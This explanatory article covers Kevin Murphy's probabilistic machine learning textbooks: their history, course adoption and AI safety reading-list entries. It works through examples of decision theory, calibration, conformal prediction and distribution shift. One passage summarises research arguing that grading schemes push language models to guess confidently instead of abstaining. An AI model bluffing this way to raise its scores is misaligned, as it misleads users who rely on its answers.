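# Kevin P. Murphy's textbooks and the teaching of uncertainty and reliability in machine learning

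## The three textbooks and who learns from them

Computer scientist Kevin P. Murphy has written three large textbooks on machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and use them to predict new cases. MIT Press published *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012), *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction* (2022) and *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023). In each book, Murphy presents the subject through probability theory and Bayesian decision theory, which means choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under one's current probabilities. Universities in the United States and Canada use the books in courses. The 2012 book also appears on two reading lists for aspiring researchers in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

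Murphy was born in Ireland and grew up in England. He took degrees at Cambridge, the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, then did a postdoc at MIT. According to his biography on the University of British Columbia (UBC) website, he was a professor of computer science and statistics there from 2004 to 2012. After getting tenure he went to Google in California on sabbatical and stayed. On his homepage, *Kevin P Murphy*, he dates his resignation from UBC to 15 May 2012 and says he no longer teaches. The 2012 book therefore dates from his teaching years, and in its preface he thanks "generations of UBC students" for their comments on drafts. He wrote the other two at Google, and in the preface to the *Introduction* he thanks his manager there for letting him spend company time on it.

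His current post is less clear. His undated UBC biography describes him as a Principal Research Scientist and Director at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a team of 28. The programme entry for a workshop talk at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, also lists him at Google DeepMind (*Invited Talk # 8 Kevin Murphy (Google DeepMind)*, 2026), and his own list, *Some recent talks by Kevin Murphy*, dates that talk to April 2026. Four months later, Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gave UBC as his only affiliation, but he is still an adjunct professor there and could have signed the paper that way without having left Google.

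### The probabilistic approach

Murphy opens the 2012 book with the view that probability theory offers the best tools for making machines learn from data. He notes that machine learning involves uncertainty about which prediction or decision is best given the data, which model is best, and what to measure next. He therefore treats every unknown quantity as a random variable with a probability distribution. These quantities include the label of a new example and the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The cover of the *Introduction* shows the simplest case, in which a neural network receives a handwritten digit and outputs a histogram with a probability for each of the ten digits, instead of a single answer such as "7".

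A small calculation shows what this buys. Suppose a machine part passes three tests out of three, and someone asks how likely it is to pass a fourth. Maximum likelihood estimation, a standard way of fitting a model, picks the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. Here that value is a pass rate of 100%, which is a rash thing to believe after three tests. A Bayesian calculation starts instead from a prior, a distribution over possible pass rates θ before any testing, and updates it on the data D by Bayes' rule:

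p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The Bayesian calculation then averages the prediction over all values of θ, weighted by this updated distribution. If every pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible under the prior, the chance of a fourth pass is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. With 300 passes out of 300, the same formula gives 301/302, about 99.7%, and the two methods nearly agree. The difference between them matters when data are scarce, and it arises because only the Bayesian calculation accounts for the uncertainty about θ that remains after three tests.

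Both methods use probability, though, which is partly why Murphy left the word "Bayesian" out of the titles. People usually call an approach Bayesian when it applies probability to every inference, including inferences about parameters. Murphy remarks that the term "tends to elicit very strong reactions", for or against depending on whom one asks, and says he prefers "probabilistic" because it is more neutral. His other reason is that he often uses maximum likelihood, which is probabilistic but not Bayesian. The 2012 book still criticizes frequentist statistics, the rival school, which puts no probabilities on parameters. Its table of contents includes a section on "Pathologies of frequentist statistics", with subsections called "p-values considered harmful" and "Why isn't everyone a Bayesian?" The International Society for Bayesian Analysis gave the book its De Groot prize for statistical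 writing in 2013.

The approach also shapes the books' structure. Murphy keeps the model (the assumptions about how the data arise) separate from the algorithm (the procedure that fits it), and he did not want to write a cookbook of separate tricks. The 2012 chapter on logistic regression, a basic method for sorting cases into classes, states the model once, then covers several ways to fit it by maximum likelihood, including steepest descent and Newton's method, before turning to a Bayesian version. A student who learns this way can change the fitting procedure without relearning what the model assumes.

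In 2026 Murphy was working on one of the questions in the 2012 preface, "what to measure next". His *Model Discovery Agent* describes a program that tries to find the equations behind a physical or biological system from very few experiments. The program keeps a pool of candidate models and uses Bayes' rule to weight each one by how well it accounts for the data so far. It then runs the experiment that should best distinguish the candidates. In the chemistry tests it began with three measured reaction rates and chose 22 further experiments, and for a given number of experiments its predictions had lower error than those of the methods Murphy compared it with. The program uses a large language model only to propose new candidates when none of the existing ones fits. The rest is numerical fitting and the kind of probability calculation that the 2012 book teaches.

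### From a second edition to two new books

Murphy's 2012 textbook has no later editions, although he set out to write one. He gives the history in the preface to the *Introduction*, dated August 2021. The 2012 book ran to about 1,200 pages and covered the field fairly completely as it then stood. He finished it in March 2012. Later that year, a deep neural network (one with many layers) won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that attention across the field shifted to deep learning. The 2012 book covers deep learning as a topic of its own only in its last chapter.

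In 2018 he decided to write a second edition to catch up. By March 2020 the draft had grown to about 1,600 pages with many topics still to come, and MIT Press told him he would have to split it into two volumes. When the pandemic arrived, Murphy put the book aside to help develop the risk score in Google's exposure notification app and to work on forecasting projects. He returned to it that fall. To make up for lost time, he asked colleagues to write sections. He credits 24 people, many of them at Google or DeepMind, with helping to write parts of *Advanced Topics*.

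Murphy followed his 2012 textbook with two new books, the *Introduction* and *Advanced Topics*. He says they contain nearly all of the 2012 material, divided fairly evenly between them, and that both add new material. On his page for the series, *Probabilistic machine learning*, he numbers the three works Book 0, Book 1 and Book 2.

A student who reads only the *Introduction* in place of the 2012 book misses about half of what the older book covered. The chapter numbers also differ. Chapter 5 is "Bayesian statistics" in the 2012 book and "Decision Theory" in the *Introduction*, so two students told to read "Murphy, chapter 5", with no year given, could end up reading about different subjects.

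### In university courses

Murphy wrote the 2012 book for upper-level undergraduates and beginning graduate students in computer science, statistics, electrical engineering, econometrics or any other field with enough mathematics. He assumes they know multivariate calculus, probability, linear algebra and some programming. Some courses that use his books rely on them much more than others.

MIT's graduate machine learning course relies on them most. Its instructors list only the *Introduction* and *Advanced Topics* as primary textbooks, and they recommend nine other works. The list is undated, but one of the nine is from 2025, so it is recent. The two volumes began as one overgrown draft and hold more than a single course can use. The list doesn't specify chapters, so it is unclear how much of either book students have to read.

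UC Irvine's *CS 274A* uses *Mathematics for Machine Learning* by Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong as its main text and Murphy's *Introduction* as a secondary reference. The instructors describe the *Introduction* as an in-depth text, more research-oriented than the other two books they list, with "far more material than we will be able to cover" in ten weeks. They name eleven chapters as most relevant to the class: the opening chapters on probability, statistics, decision theory and information theory, the chapters on linear models, and the one on clustering. They leave out the three chapters on neural networks. The course therefore uses Murphy's book as a guide to statistical reasoning, including decision theory.

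In fall 2024, the instructors of McGill's COMP 551 chose optional readings from four books to go with the lecture slides. Two of the four were Murphy's 2012 book and his *Introduction*. They evidently still found the 2012 book useful two years after its successor came out.

These three courses, at three universities, are too few to show how common the books are in teaching. Their syllabuses also show only what instructors recommend, and a student at McGill can follow the slides without opening either book.

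The ten endorsements on the website of *Advanced Topics* include first-hand accounts of how Murphy's books have been used. Emily Fox of Stanford writes that she repeatedly chose the 2012 book as the primary textbook for teaching undergraduate, master's and PhD students, and that the new series would be the "go-to book" for her Stanford courses. Frank Wood of UBC counted the earlier work among the three or four books that he told students and colleagues to own. Only Yixin Wang of the University of Michigan writes as a former learner, "a researcher trained by Murphy's 2012 book".

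The general praise is weak evidence because endorsements on a book's own website are chosen to be favorable, and because two of the ten endorsers, Geoff Hinton and Zoubin Ghahramani, give Google as one of their affiliations. The reports of what people did are stronger evidence. Fox describes her own choice of textbook over several courses, and Wang describes Wang's own training, so both are in a position to know. But the selection leaves out anyone who tried the book in a course and gave it up. Fox's remark about the new series also described only a plan, which is weaker evidence than a syllabus would be.

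Activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site where Murphy publishes the Python code that accompanies the series, is a cruder sign of interest. By spring 2026, about 7,000 users had starred the code, which works like bookmarking it, and there were about 1,600 forks, copies that people make in order to change the code. A fork suggests that someone at least meant to run something, whereas starring takes only one click, but forks don't show whether people had read the chapter first.

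Murphy also teaches through lectures. His February seminar at UBC (2023) followed the structure of *Advanced Topics*, dividing machine learning into prediction, generation, discovery and control. His list of talks includes a lecture with nearly the same four headings that September in Ghana, at the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine learning researchers and students.

### On AI safety reading lists

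In August 2016 Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), a guide to background reading, for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It was for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees, and for people from other disciplines who were thinking of moving into the field. Machine learning is the first subject on his list. He calls it "the modern probabilistic approach to artificial intelligence", a description that would also fit Murphy's textbooks, and says that its algorithms learn to predict from data that are usually independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example is drawn separately from the same fixed source.

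The first textbook under that heading is Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. Murphy's is second, with the note "alternative to Bishop", so a student could have followed the syllabus without reading Murphy. Leike gives chapter ranges for many of the other books to indicate what a newcomer should know, but he gives none for Murphy or Bishop, which left students who chose Murphy with little help on where to begin.

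A note on the syllabus refers readers to the bibliography of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley, as more comprehensive and current. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours added a notice that the field had moved on substantially since 2016, and pointed readers to newer courses and resources.

The Center's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, archived on gwern.net, rates each entry from 1 (highest priority) to 5. It gives Murphy's 2012 book a 2, with the comment "A modern textbook on machine learning." Bishop's book also gets a 2, as does Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Leike calls the standard textbook of its field. The only introductory textbooks rated 1 are *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville and Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*.

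The two lists shouldn't be counted as independent recommendations of Murphy's book, because one almost certainly borrowed from the other, or both from a third. Both misspell David MacKay's name as "McKay" and recommend the same parts of his textbook. Both also list chapters 1 to 6 of Michael Nielsen's introduction to neural networks with the same note, "more entry-level". The recommendation of Murphy may have been copied too.

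Both lists also date from before the *Introduction* and *Advanced Topics*, so the book they listed for newcomers to AI safety was the 2012 one. Its table of contents has no entry for calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. It also has no entry for distribution shift, which occurs when a model is used on data unlike its training data. Murphy first gave distribution shift a full chapter in *Advanced Topics*.

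## How the books teach decisions and calibration

Murphy presents prediction as a step on the way to a decision, and he teaches one rule for making that decision:

a* = argmin_a Σ_y L(y, a) p(y | x)

In this rule, x is what the decision-maker has observed, such as a patient's test results, and y is the unknown fact, such as whether the patient is ill. The model gives p(y | x), the probability of each possible y given x. The loss L(y, a) measures how bad it is to take action a when the truth is y. Multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over all values of y gives the action's expected loss. "Argmin" selects the action with the smallest expected loss, called a*.

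### Acting on a probability

Suppose a clinic can treat a patient, leave the patient untreated or refer the patient to a specialist. The loss is 1 for treating a healthy patient, 10 for leaving an ill one untreated, and 0.5 for referring either. Treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one untreated has zero loss. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected losses are as follows.

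| Action | Expected cost | At p = 60% | At p = 40% | At p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 − p | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Leave untreated | 10p | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Refer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Referral has the lowest expected loss when p is between 5% and 50%. A patient at 60% therefore gets treatment, with an expected loss of 0.4. But suppose only 40% of the patients to whom the model gives 60% are ill. Treating them then has an average loss of 0.6, and referral would have been better. The clinic applied the rule correctly but chose the wrong action because the model's probability was too high.

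This clinic needs more than accurate labels. A classifier that outputs only the more probable label would output "healthy" both for a patient with a 20% chance of being ill and for one with a 1% chance, although the clinic should refer the first and send the second home. Labels are enough only when all mistakes are equally bad and the model has to pick a label, because the rule then reduces to choosing the most probable one.

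Referral is an example of a reject option, which lets a model abstain or pass a case to someone else when every direct answer has a higher expected loss. probml's *Bayesian decision theory*, a notebook in the public code for the decision chapter of the *Introduction*, gives a general version. If a wrong label has loss λe and abstaining has loss λr, then choosing a label with probability p has an expected loss of λe(1 − p). That is lower than λr only when p is above 1 − λr/λe. For example, if the loss from abstaining is a tenth of the loss from an error, the model should answer only when its best label has a probability above 90%. The notebook uses medicine and finance as motivation, where one kind of error can be far worse than the other, but its formula assigns the same loss λe to every error. The clinic's errors have unequal losses, which is why its referral zone runs from 5% to 50% instead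 of being symmetric around 50%.

The notebook also works through a doctor's choice between doing nothing and giving a COVID drug. Losses are measured in quality-adjusted life years, or years of life weighted by health. An infected young patient loses 60 if left untreated and an infected old patient loses 10. The drug is unpleasant enough to count as a loss of 8 for anyone who takes it. One patient in ten is infected. The test is positive for 87.5% of infected patients and negative for 97.5% of uninfected patients, so a patient who tests positive has a 79.5% chance of being infected. If a young patient tests positive, doing nothing has an expected loss of 47.7, so the doctor gives the drug. If an old patient tests positive, the expected loss is 7.95, just under the drug's 8, so the doctor withholds it.

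A better test, which detects 97.5% of infections, raises the old patient's probability of infection to 81.3% and reverses the doctor's decision. "Infected" was already the most probable label, so measuring label accuracy would not reveal the difference. An error of one percentage point in the probability could lead the doctor to choose the wrong treatment without changing any patient's label.

### Measuring calibration

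ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (2026) illustrates calibration with weather forecasting. In the long run, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. The clinic's model fails this test at 60%.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into groups of similar value and, in each group, finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency. The error is the average of those gaps, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Suppose the clinic's model gives half of its patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 40% of that half are ill. It gives the other half a 10% chance, and 10% of them are ill. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.10.

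Across the two halves, 25% of patients are ill, so a model that gave everyone 25% would lower the error to zero without helping the doctors tell one patient from another. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, a 2025 paper, criticizes much of the recent machine learning literature for judging probabilities by calibration metrics, most often this one, when statisticians had dealt with the problem decades earlier by inventing proper scoring rules. Daniel Ramos Castro made the same case in a talk for AUDIAS, a research group at the Autonomous University of Madrid, arguing that calibration metrics capture only one aspect of quality.

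A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Both are proper. The absolute distance between p and y is not, because a forecaster who believes 40% would expect the lowest penalty from reporting 0%. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.4(1 − p)² + 0.6p², which is smallest at p = 40%. The two proper rules differ most at the extremes. If someone gives 0% to an event that then happens, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log penalty is infinite.

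The clinic's patients show how the measures can disagree.

| Forecasts for the two halves | Calibration error | Brier score | Clinic's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% (the original model) | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.55 |
| 25% and 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 40% and 10% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast of 25% has the worst Brier score, but it costs the clinic less than the original model because it puts every patient in the referral zone, and referral happens to be right for both halves. If referral cost 0.8 instead of 0.5, the constant forecast would have the highest cost of the three, at 0.75 per patient compared with 0.70 for each of the others. A proper scoring rule rewards information that may matter for one decision and not for another, so a clinic that knows its own costs should compare models by those costs as well.

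### Correcting a model's probabilities

A developer can often improve calibration without retraining the model. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both adjust the logit, the raw score z that the model turns into a probability. With two classes, the conversion is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 gives 50%, 0.41 gives 60% and −2.20 gives 10%.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T. The developer picks the T that gives the best log score on labeled examples that the model did not train on. A value above 1 pulls all forecasts toward 50%, and a value below 1 pushes them away. Platt scaling replaces each logit z with Az + B and fits A and B to the labeled examples, so it can shift the forecasts as well as stretch or shrink them.

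The shift matters for the clinic because temperature scaling with two classes cannot move a 60% forecast below 50%. It divides the logit by a positive number, so a positive logit stays positive, and the clinic would keep treating patients it should refer. On a large sample of its patients, the best T is about 1.18, which changes 60% to 58.5% and 10% to 13.4%. The log score improves slightly, but the expected calibration error rises from 0.10 to 0.11 because the 10% forecasts, which were right, have become worse. Platt scaling with A = 0.69 and B = −0.68 changes 60% to 40% and leaves 10% unchanged.

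Temperature scaling suits a model whose forecasts are too extreme in both directions, which has been a common fault of large neural networks. It never changes which label is most probable, so it can't reduce accuracy. John Platt devised his method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers that output a score that can't be read directly as a probability. Murphy covers this problem in the *Introduction* under the heading "Converting SVM outputs into probabilities". Both corrections depend on the labeled sample resembling later patients, so they can fail if the population changes.

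### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) that the method works with any pre-trained model, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

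In a simple version, the developer takes 99 labeled examples held out from training and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true label, so higher scores mean worse predictions. For a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new case includes every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. The score of the new case's true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

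This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples, old and new, is equally probable. It does not require calibrated probabilities or any particular distribution of the data. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) applies the method to several kinds of predictor, including nearest-neighbor methods and support vector machines. The quality of the predictor affects the size of the sets. A bad predictor can meet the 90% target by including nearly every label, which makes its sets valid but uninformative.

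With a large sample from the clinic, the cutoff for a 90% target would be 0.6. Patients at 60% would get the set {ill, healthy}, and patients at 10% would get {healthy}. The sets contain the truth for everyone in the first half and for 90% of the second, or 95% overall, so the guarantee holds. Yet they miss every ill patient in the second half, a fifth of the clinic's ill patients. If the clinic sent home everyone whose set was {healthy}, the average loss would be 1 per patient sent home, twice the loss from referral.

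The guarantee holds on average over all patients, so coverage can be lower for some groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) examines the choice between average coverage and stronger guarantees. Separate cutoffs for ill and healthy patients would guarantee 90% coverage for each group, but in this clinic every patient would then get both labels. When patients differ in continuous measurements such as blood pressure, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual under every possible distribution without returning sets too large to be useful. Conformal prediction also doesn't account for how serious different errors are, so the clinic would still need trustworthy probabilities to choose an action.

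### From one section to several chapters

In the 2012 book, Murphy covers Bayesian decision theory in section 5.7, which starts on page 174 at the end of the chapter on Bayesian statistics. The section includes estimates under common loss functions and the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. By then, students have met several classifiers. Calibration does not appear in the headings, though the book may mention it in passing.

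The first volume of *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, the *Introduction*, has a chapter on decision theory in its opening part, "Foundations". It comes before the chapters on linear models and neural networks, so students learn how to use a probability before they study most of the models that produce one. In the August 2021 draft, the chapter starts on page 163 and includes a section on probabilistic prediction problems as well as the choice of labels. None of the chapter's headings mention calibration.

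*Advanced Topics* has a section of about four pages on calibration, starting on page 572, right after one on proper scoring rules. Conformal prediction follows on page 579 and gets about the same space. Someone who stops after the *Introduction* has therefore had a full chapter on acting on probabilities but no section devoted to checking whether they are calibrated. That is a serious gap for a student who will go on to build systems that doctors or banks rely on.

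*Advanced Topics* also has a chapter of about 40 pages on decisions under uncertainty, starting on page 1093. One of its subjects is the value of information, the most a decision-maker should give up to learn something before acting. The clinic's referral is an example if the specialist is always right. Treating a patient whose true chance of illness is 60% without referral has an expected loss of 0.4. Knowing the truth would reduce that to zero, so referral is worth at most 0.4 and isn't justified if its own loss is 0.5. For a patient at 40%, referral is worth up to 0.6, which is more than that loss.

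The chapter then moves from single decisions to sequences of decisions, in which each action changes the situation for the next. Murphy continues this subject in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, a free manuscript that he first posted in December 2024 and has since revised. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions. The manuscript covers the main types of methods and their use with large language models.

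### Guessing and abstaining in language models

Language models have a version of the reject option when they can reply that they do not know instead of answering a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first stage of training tends to produce calibrated models, because it minimizes a log score on text, and that later stages can make them less calibrated. The paper also attributes hallucination partly to how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining.

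Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75% the deduction is 3 points, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 75%. This is the reject rule from Murphy's notebook with points in place of losses. To follow it, a model still needs good estimates of how likely its answers are to be right.

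Measuring a model's calibration requires comparing its stated probabilities with how often its answers are right, not counting how often it abstains. A model that declined every question would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless. The right threshold for abstaining depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the person asking. An error may do little harm in a pub quiz, but a doctor checking a dose would want the model to abstain far more often.

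## How the books teach distribution shift

The usual ways of training and testing models assume that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Distribution shift violates this assumption, and a model that is well calibrated at one hospital can be badly miscalibrated at another.

Murphy's 2012 book has no heading on distribution shift, although researchers had already studied it for years. His publisher, MIT Press, had released a collection on the subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, in 2009. *Advanced Topics* has a chapter of about 35 pages on it, "Beyond the iid assumption", starting on page 727. The chapter covers how to detect a shift, train models that withstand one, and adapt a model after one has happened.

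### Four types of shift

Murphy sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, where x is the input and y the label. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The joint distribution p(x, y) can always be factored as either p(x)p(y | x) or p(y)p(x | y), so the choice between them depends on what causes what. When the inputs cause the label, p(x) and p(y | x) can change separately, and when the label causes the inputs, p(y) and p(x | y) can. This gives four types of shift, one for each distribution that can change. The lecture slides for MIT's *Dataset shift* illustrate the first direction with a patient's current health affecting their future health, and the second with a disease causing symptoms.

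| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | A clinic sees younger patients, but the risk at each age is the same |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x) | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, so the same scan gets a different label |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | A disease becomes rarer, but its symptoms stay the same |
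| Manifestation shift | p(x given y) | p(y) | A new strain of a virus causes different symptoms |

In a blog post, NannyML, which makes software for monitoring models in use, credits Murphy with this arrangement and prefers it to the common practice of listing label shift beside covariate and concept shift as if all three applied to the same problems. Murphy probably took the term "manifestation shift" from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), which proposed it as a clearer name for what machine learning researchers called conditional shift. Usage still varies, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses only two main types, covariate and concept shift.

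### Why the type matters

Suppose a hospital where 10% of patients are ill trains a calibrated model, and a clinic where only 1% are ill starts using it. The model gives one of the clinic's patients a 60% chance of being ill. If the disease looks the same in both places, p(x | y) has stayed the same and this is label shift. Bayes' rule then gives the correction, which is easiest to see in odds:

odds of illness given x = odds before seeing x × p(x | ill) / p(x | healthy)

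The ratio at the end is the same in both places. The odds before seeing x fall from 1 to 9 at the hospital to 1 to 99 at the clinic, a factor of 11. The model's 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, and dividing by 11 gives 0.136, or a probability of 12%. With the losses used earlier, the best action changes from treatment to referral. A patient's probability of 10% would drop to 1%, and the clinic would send that patient home instead of referring them.

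The clinic can make the correction without retraining the model and needs to know only the two rates of illness. It subtracts the logarithm of 11, about 2.40, from every logit, which is Platt scaling with A = 1 and B = −2.40.

The same correction would be a mistake under covariate shift. If the clinic's patients are younger but a given age and set of test results imply the same risk as before, the 60% estimate is still valid and the clinic should treat.

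A change in the rate of illness isn't enough to tell which case applies, because covariate shift can change that rate too. In NannyML's example, a lender's low-income applicants fall from 30% of the total to 10%, medium-income applicants rise from 50% to 70%, and high-income applicants stay at 20%. The chance of default stays at 30%, 10% and 5% in the three groups, but the overall default rate falls from 15% to 11%.

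Concept and manifestation shift have no comparable formula. If hospitals label the same scans differently, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labeling changed, and say that experts may have to relabel some of the data. If the disease itself looks different, a correction needs strong assumptions about how its appearance changed.

The clinic therefore has to know the type of shift or assume one. Castro and colleagues suggest starting by asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. For photographs of skin lesions, the answer depends on where the label came from. A biopsy result would stay the same if someone retouched the photograph, so the disease causes the image and label shift is possible. A doctor's verdict of "suspicious" after looking at the photograph might change, so in that case the image causes the label. Two datasets with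 identical photographs can therefore need different corrections.

The way people collect data can also create a shift, which Murphy covers in a short section on selection bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions contains few ordinary moles. If doctors choose whom to biopsy by appearance alone, p(y | x) is the same in the dataset as in the wider population. If the disease itself affects who enters the dataset, for example through hospital admission, the result resembles label shift. When both appearance and disease affect selection, the dataset can contain an association between image and disease that does not exist in the population, and this is harder to correct.

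Some cases don't fit clearly into one of the four types. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists a change of scanner as covariate shift, which assumes that p(y | x) stays the same. Castro and colleagues classify it separately, as acquisition shift, because the scanner changes the image without changing the patient's anatomy. Their classification is safer because a new scanner can change p(y | x). If healthy tissue looks as bright on the new scanner as diseased tissue did on the old one, the same image no longer implies the same chance of illness.

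### Detecting a shift

Murphy starts with two-sample tests, which compare a batch of new inputs with a batch from training. These tests measure how surprising the difference would be if both batches had come from the same distribution. They require no labels, which is useful when labels arrive late. A clinic, for example, may not learn for months which patients were ill.

A positive result doesn't identify the type of shift. Label shift also changes p(x), because a clinic with fewer ill patients sees fewer inputs typical of illness. A pure concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged, so no test on the inputs alone can detect it. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) addresses part of this problem by classifying a detected shift as a change in disease prevalence, a change in the images, or both. The two are hard to tell apart because a new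 scanner can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. The distinction matters because adjusting the outputs for prevalence works only if nothing else has shifted.

A two-sample test needs a batch of inputs, but a clinic may want to catch a single strange one, such as a knee X-ray sent to a model for chest X-rays. A simple detector flags any input for which the model's most probable label has a low probability. This assumes that the model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, which may not hold. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 100% over the labels it was trained on, and it can still give 95% to "healthy" for a knee.

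Murphy includes selective prediction among the detection methods, but its reject option depends on the same probabilities that a shift can distort. In the label-shift example, the uncorrected model gives 60%, so the clinic treats the patient instead of referring them.

### Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles

Chapter 17 of *Advanced Topics* is about Bayesian neural networks, which address overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs by accounting for uncertainty about the model's own parameters. Ordinary training picks one setting of the network's parameters θ. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over settings and averages their predictions:

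p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is the calculation from the machine-part example, with a network's many parameters in place of a single pass rate. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so much of the chapter covers approximations.

One method Murphy lists is the deep ensemble, in which a developer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the outputs. The networks tend to agree on inputs like the training data, since all of them had to fit it, but they can disagree elsewhere. Suppose three networks give an unusual patient a 95%, 40% and 5% chance of being ill. A clinic using only the first network would treat the patient, but a clinic using all three would get an average of 47% and refer the patient.

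Averaging does not help with every shift. If all three networks learned from the hospital where 10% of patients are ill, all three could give a 60% chance of illness to the patient whose true chance at the new clinic is 12%. Their agreement would show only that the hospital's data were enough to determine the chance for a patient at the hospital. Murphy covers generalization to out-of-distribution data in a separate section of the chapter, starting on page 661.

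### Training for a shift in advance

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for several possible distributions at once. Instead of minimizing the average loss on the training data, the developer minimizes the worst average loss over a chosen set Q of distributions:

min_θ max_(q ∈ Q) E_q[L(θ)]

The guarantee doesn't apply if the model is used on data from a distribution outside the set Q. If Q is too broad, the model is less accurate because it is also prepared for cases that never arise.

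A common version takes Q to be the groups in the training data. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) tested it on photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell whether someone had blond hair, and the groups were combinations of hair color and sex. Robust training raised accuracy on the worst group from 80.8% to 87.4% and lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 94.7%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse an error is in that group than in the others.

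Importance weighting suits a developer who already has unlabeled inputs from the new setting. It assumes covariate shift, and it gives each training example the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

when computing the loss. Since p(y | x) is the same in both places, the weighted average loss on the old data equals the average loss on the new data. For NannyML's lender, low-income applicants get a weight of 10/30, or one third, medium-income applicants get 1.4, and high-income applicants get 1.

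Estimating the two densities is hard when x is an image, but a classifier can estimate their ratio directly. A University of Pennsylvania lecture describes a method in which the developer mixes equal numbers of old and new inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If r(x) is the probability that x came from the old data, then w(x) = 1/r(x) − 1. In the lender's mixture, 75% of low-income applicants come from the old data, so w(x) for them is 1/0.75 − 1, which is again one third.

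The weights can't make up for missing data. If the training set has no patients over 80, the developer can't use weights to learn how the disease affects that group. Weighting may also be unnecessary. Castro and colleagues point out that under this type of shift the correct p(y | x) is the same in both places, so a model that has learned it needs no change. Weights help mainly when the model is too simple to fit all the patients well and has to fit some better than others.

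### Adapting to a new prevalence

In the label-shift example, the clinic knew that 1% of its patients were ill. A clinic that doesn't know this rate can estimate it from unlabeled patients. Suppose that at the hospital the model gave one patient in ten a 60% probability of illness and the rest about 4.4%, which averages to the true rate of 10%. At the clinic, only one patient in twenty gets 60%, so the average output is 7.2%. This is the first estimate of the new rate. The clinic corrects every patient's odds for a rate of 7.2%, takes the average again and gets 5.6%. It repeats these steps until the estimate settles at 1%. This procedure is an example of the EM algorithm, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved quantities.

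These observations fit covariate shift equally well. In that case the model's outputs are still right, 7.2% of the clinic's patients are ill, and correcting the figure to 1% is a mistake. More unlabeled patients wouldn't show which shift occurred, but a few diagnoses would. Among 20 patients to whom the model gives a 60% probability of illness, the clinic should expect about 12 to be ill under covariate shift and two or three under label shift.

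Murphy has worked on this problem himself. He and Alexander D'Amour, a Google researcher, are two of the four authors of *Beyond Invariance*, which extends the method to a second attribute, such as the patient's sex. The classifier predicts disease y and sex z together. The method then corrects for changes in how often each combination occurs:

p_target(y, z | x) ∝ p_source(y, z | x) × p_target(y, z) / p_source(y, z)

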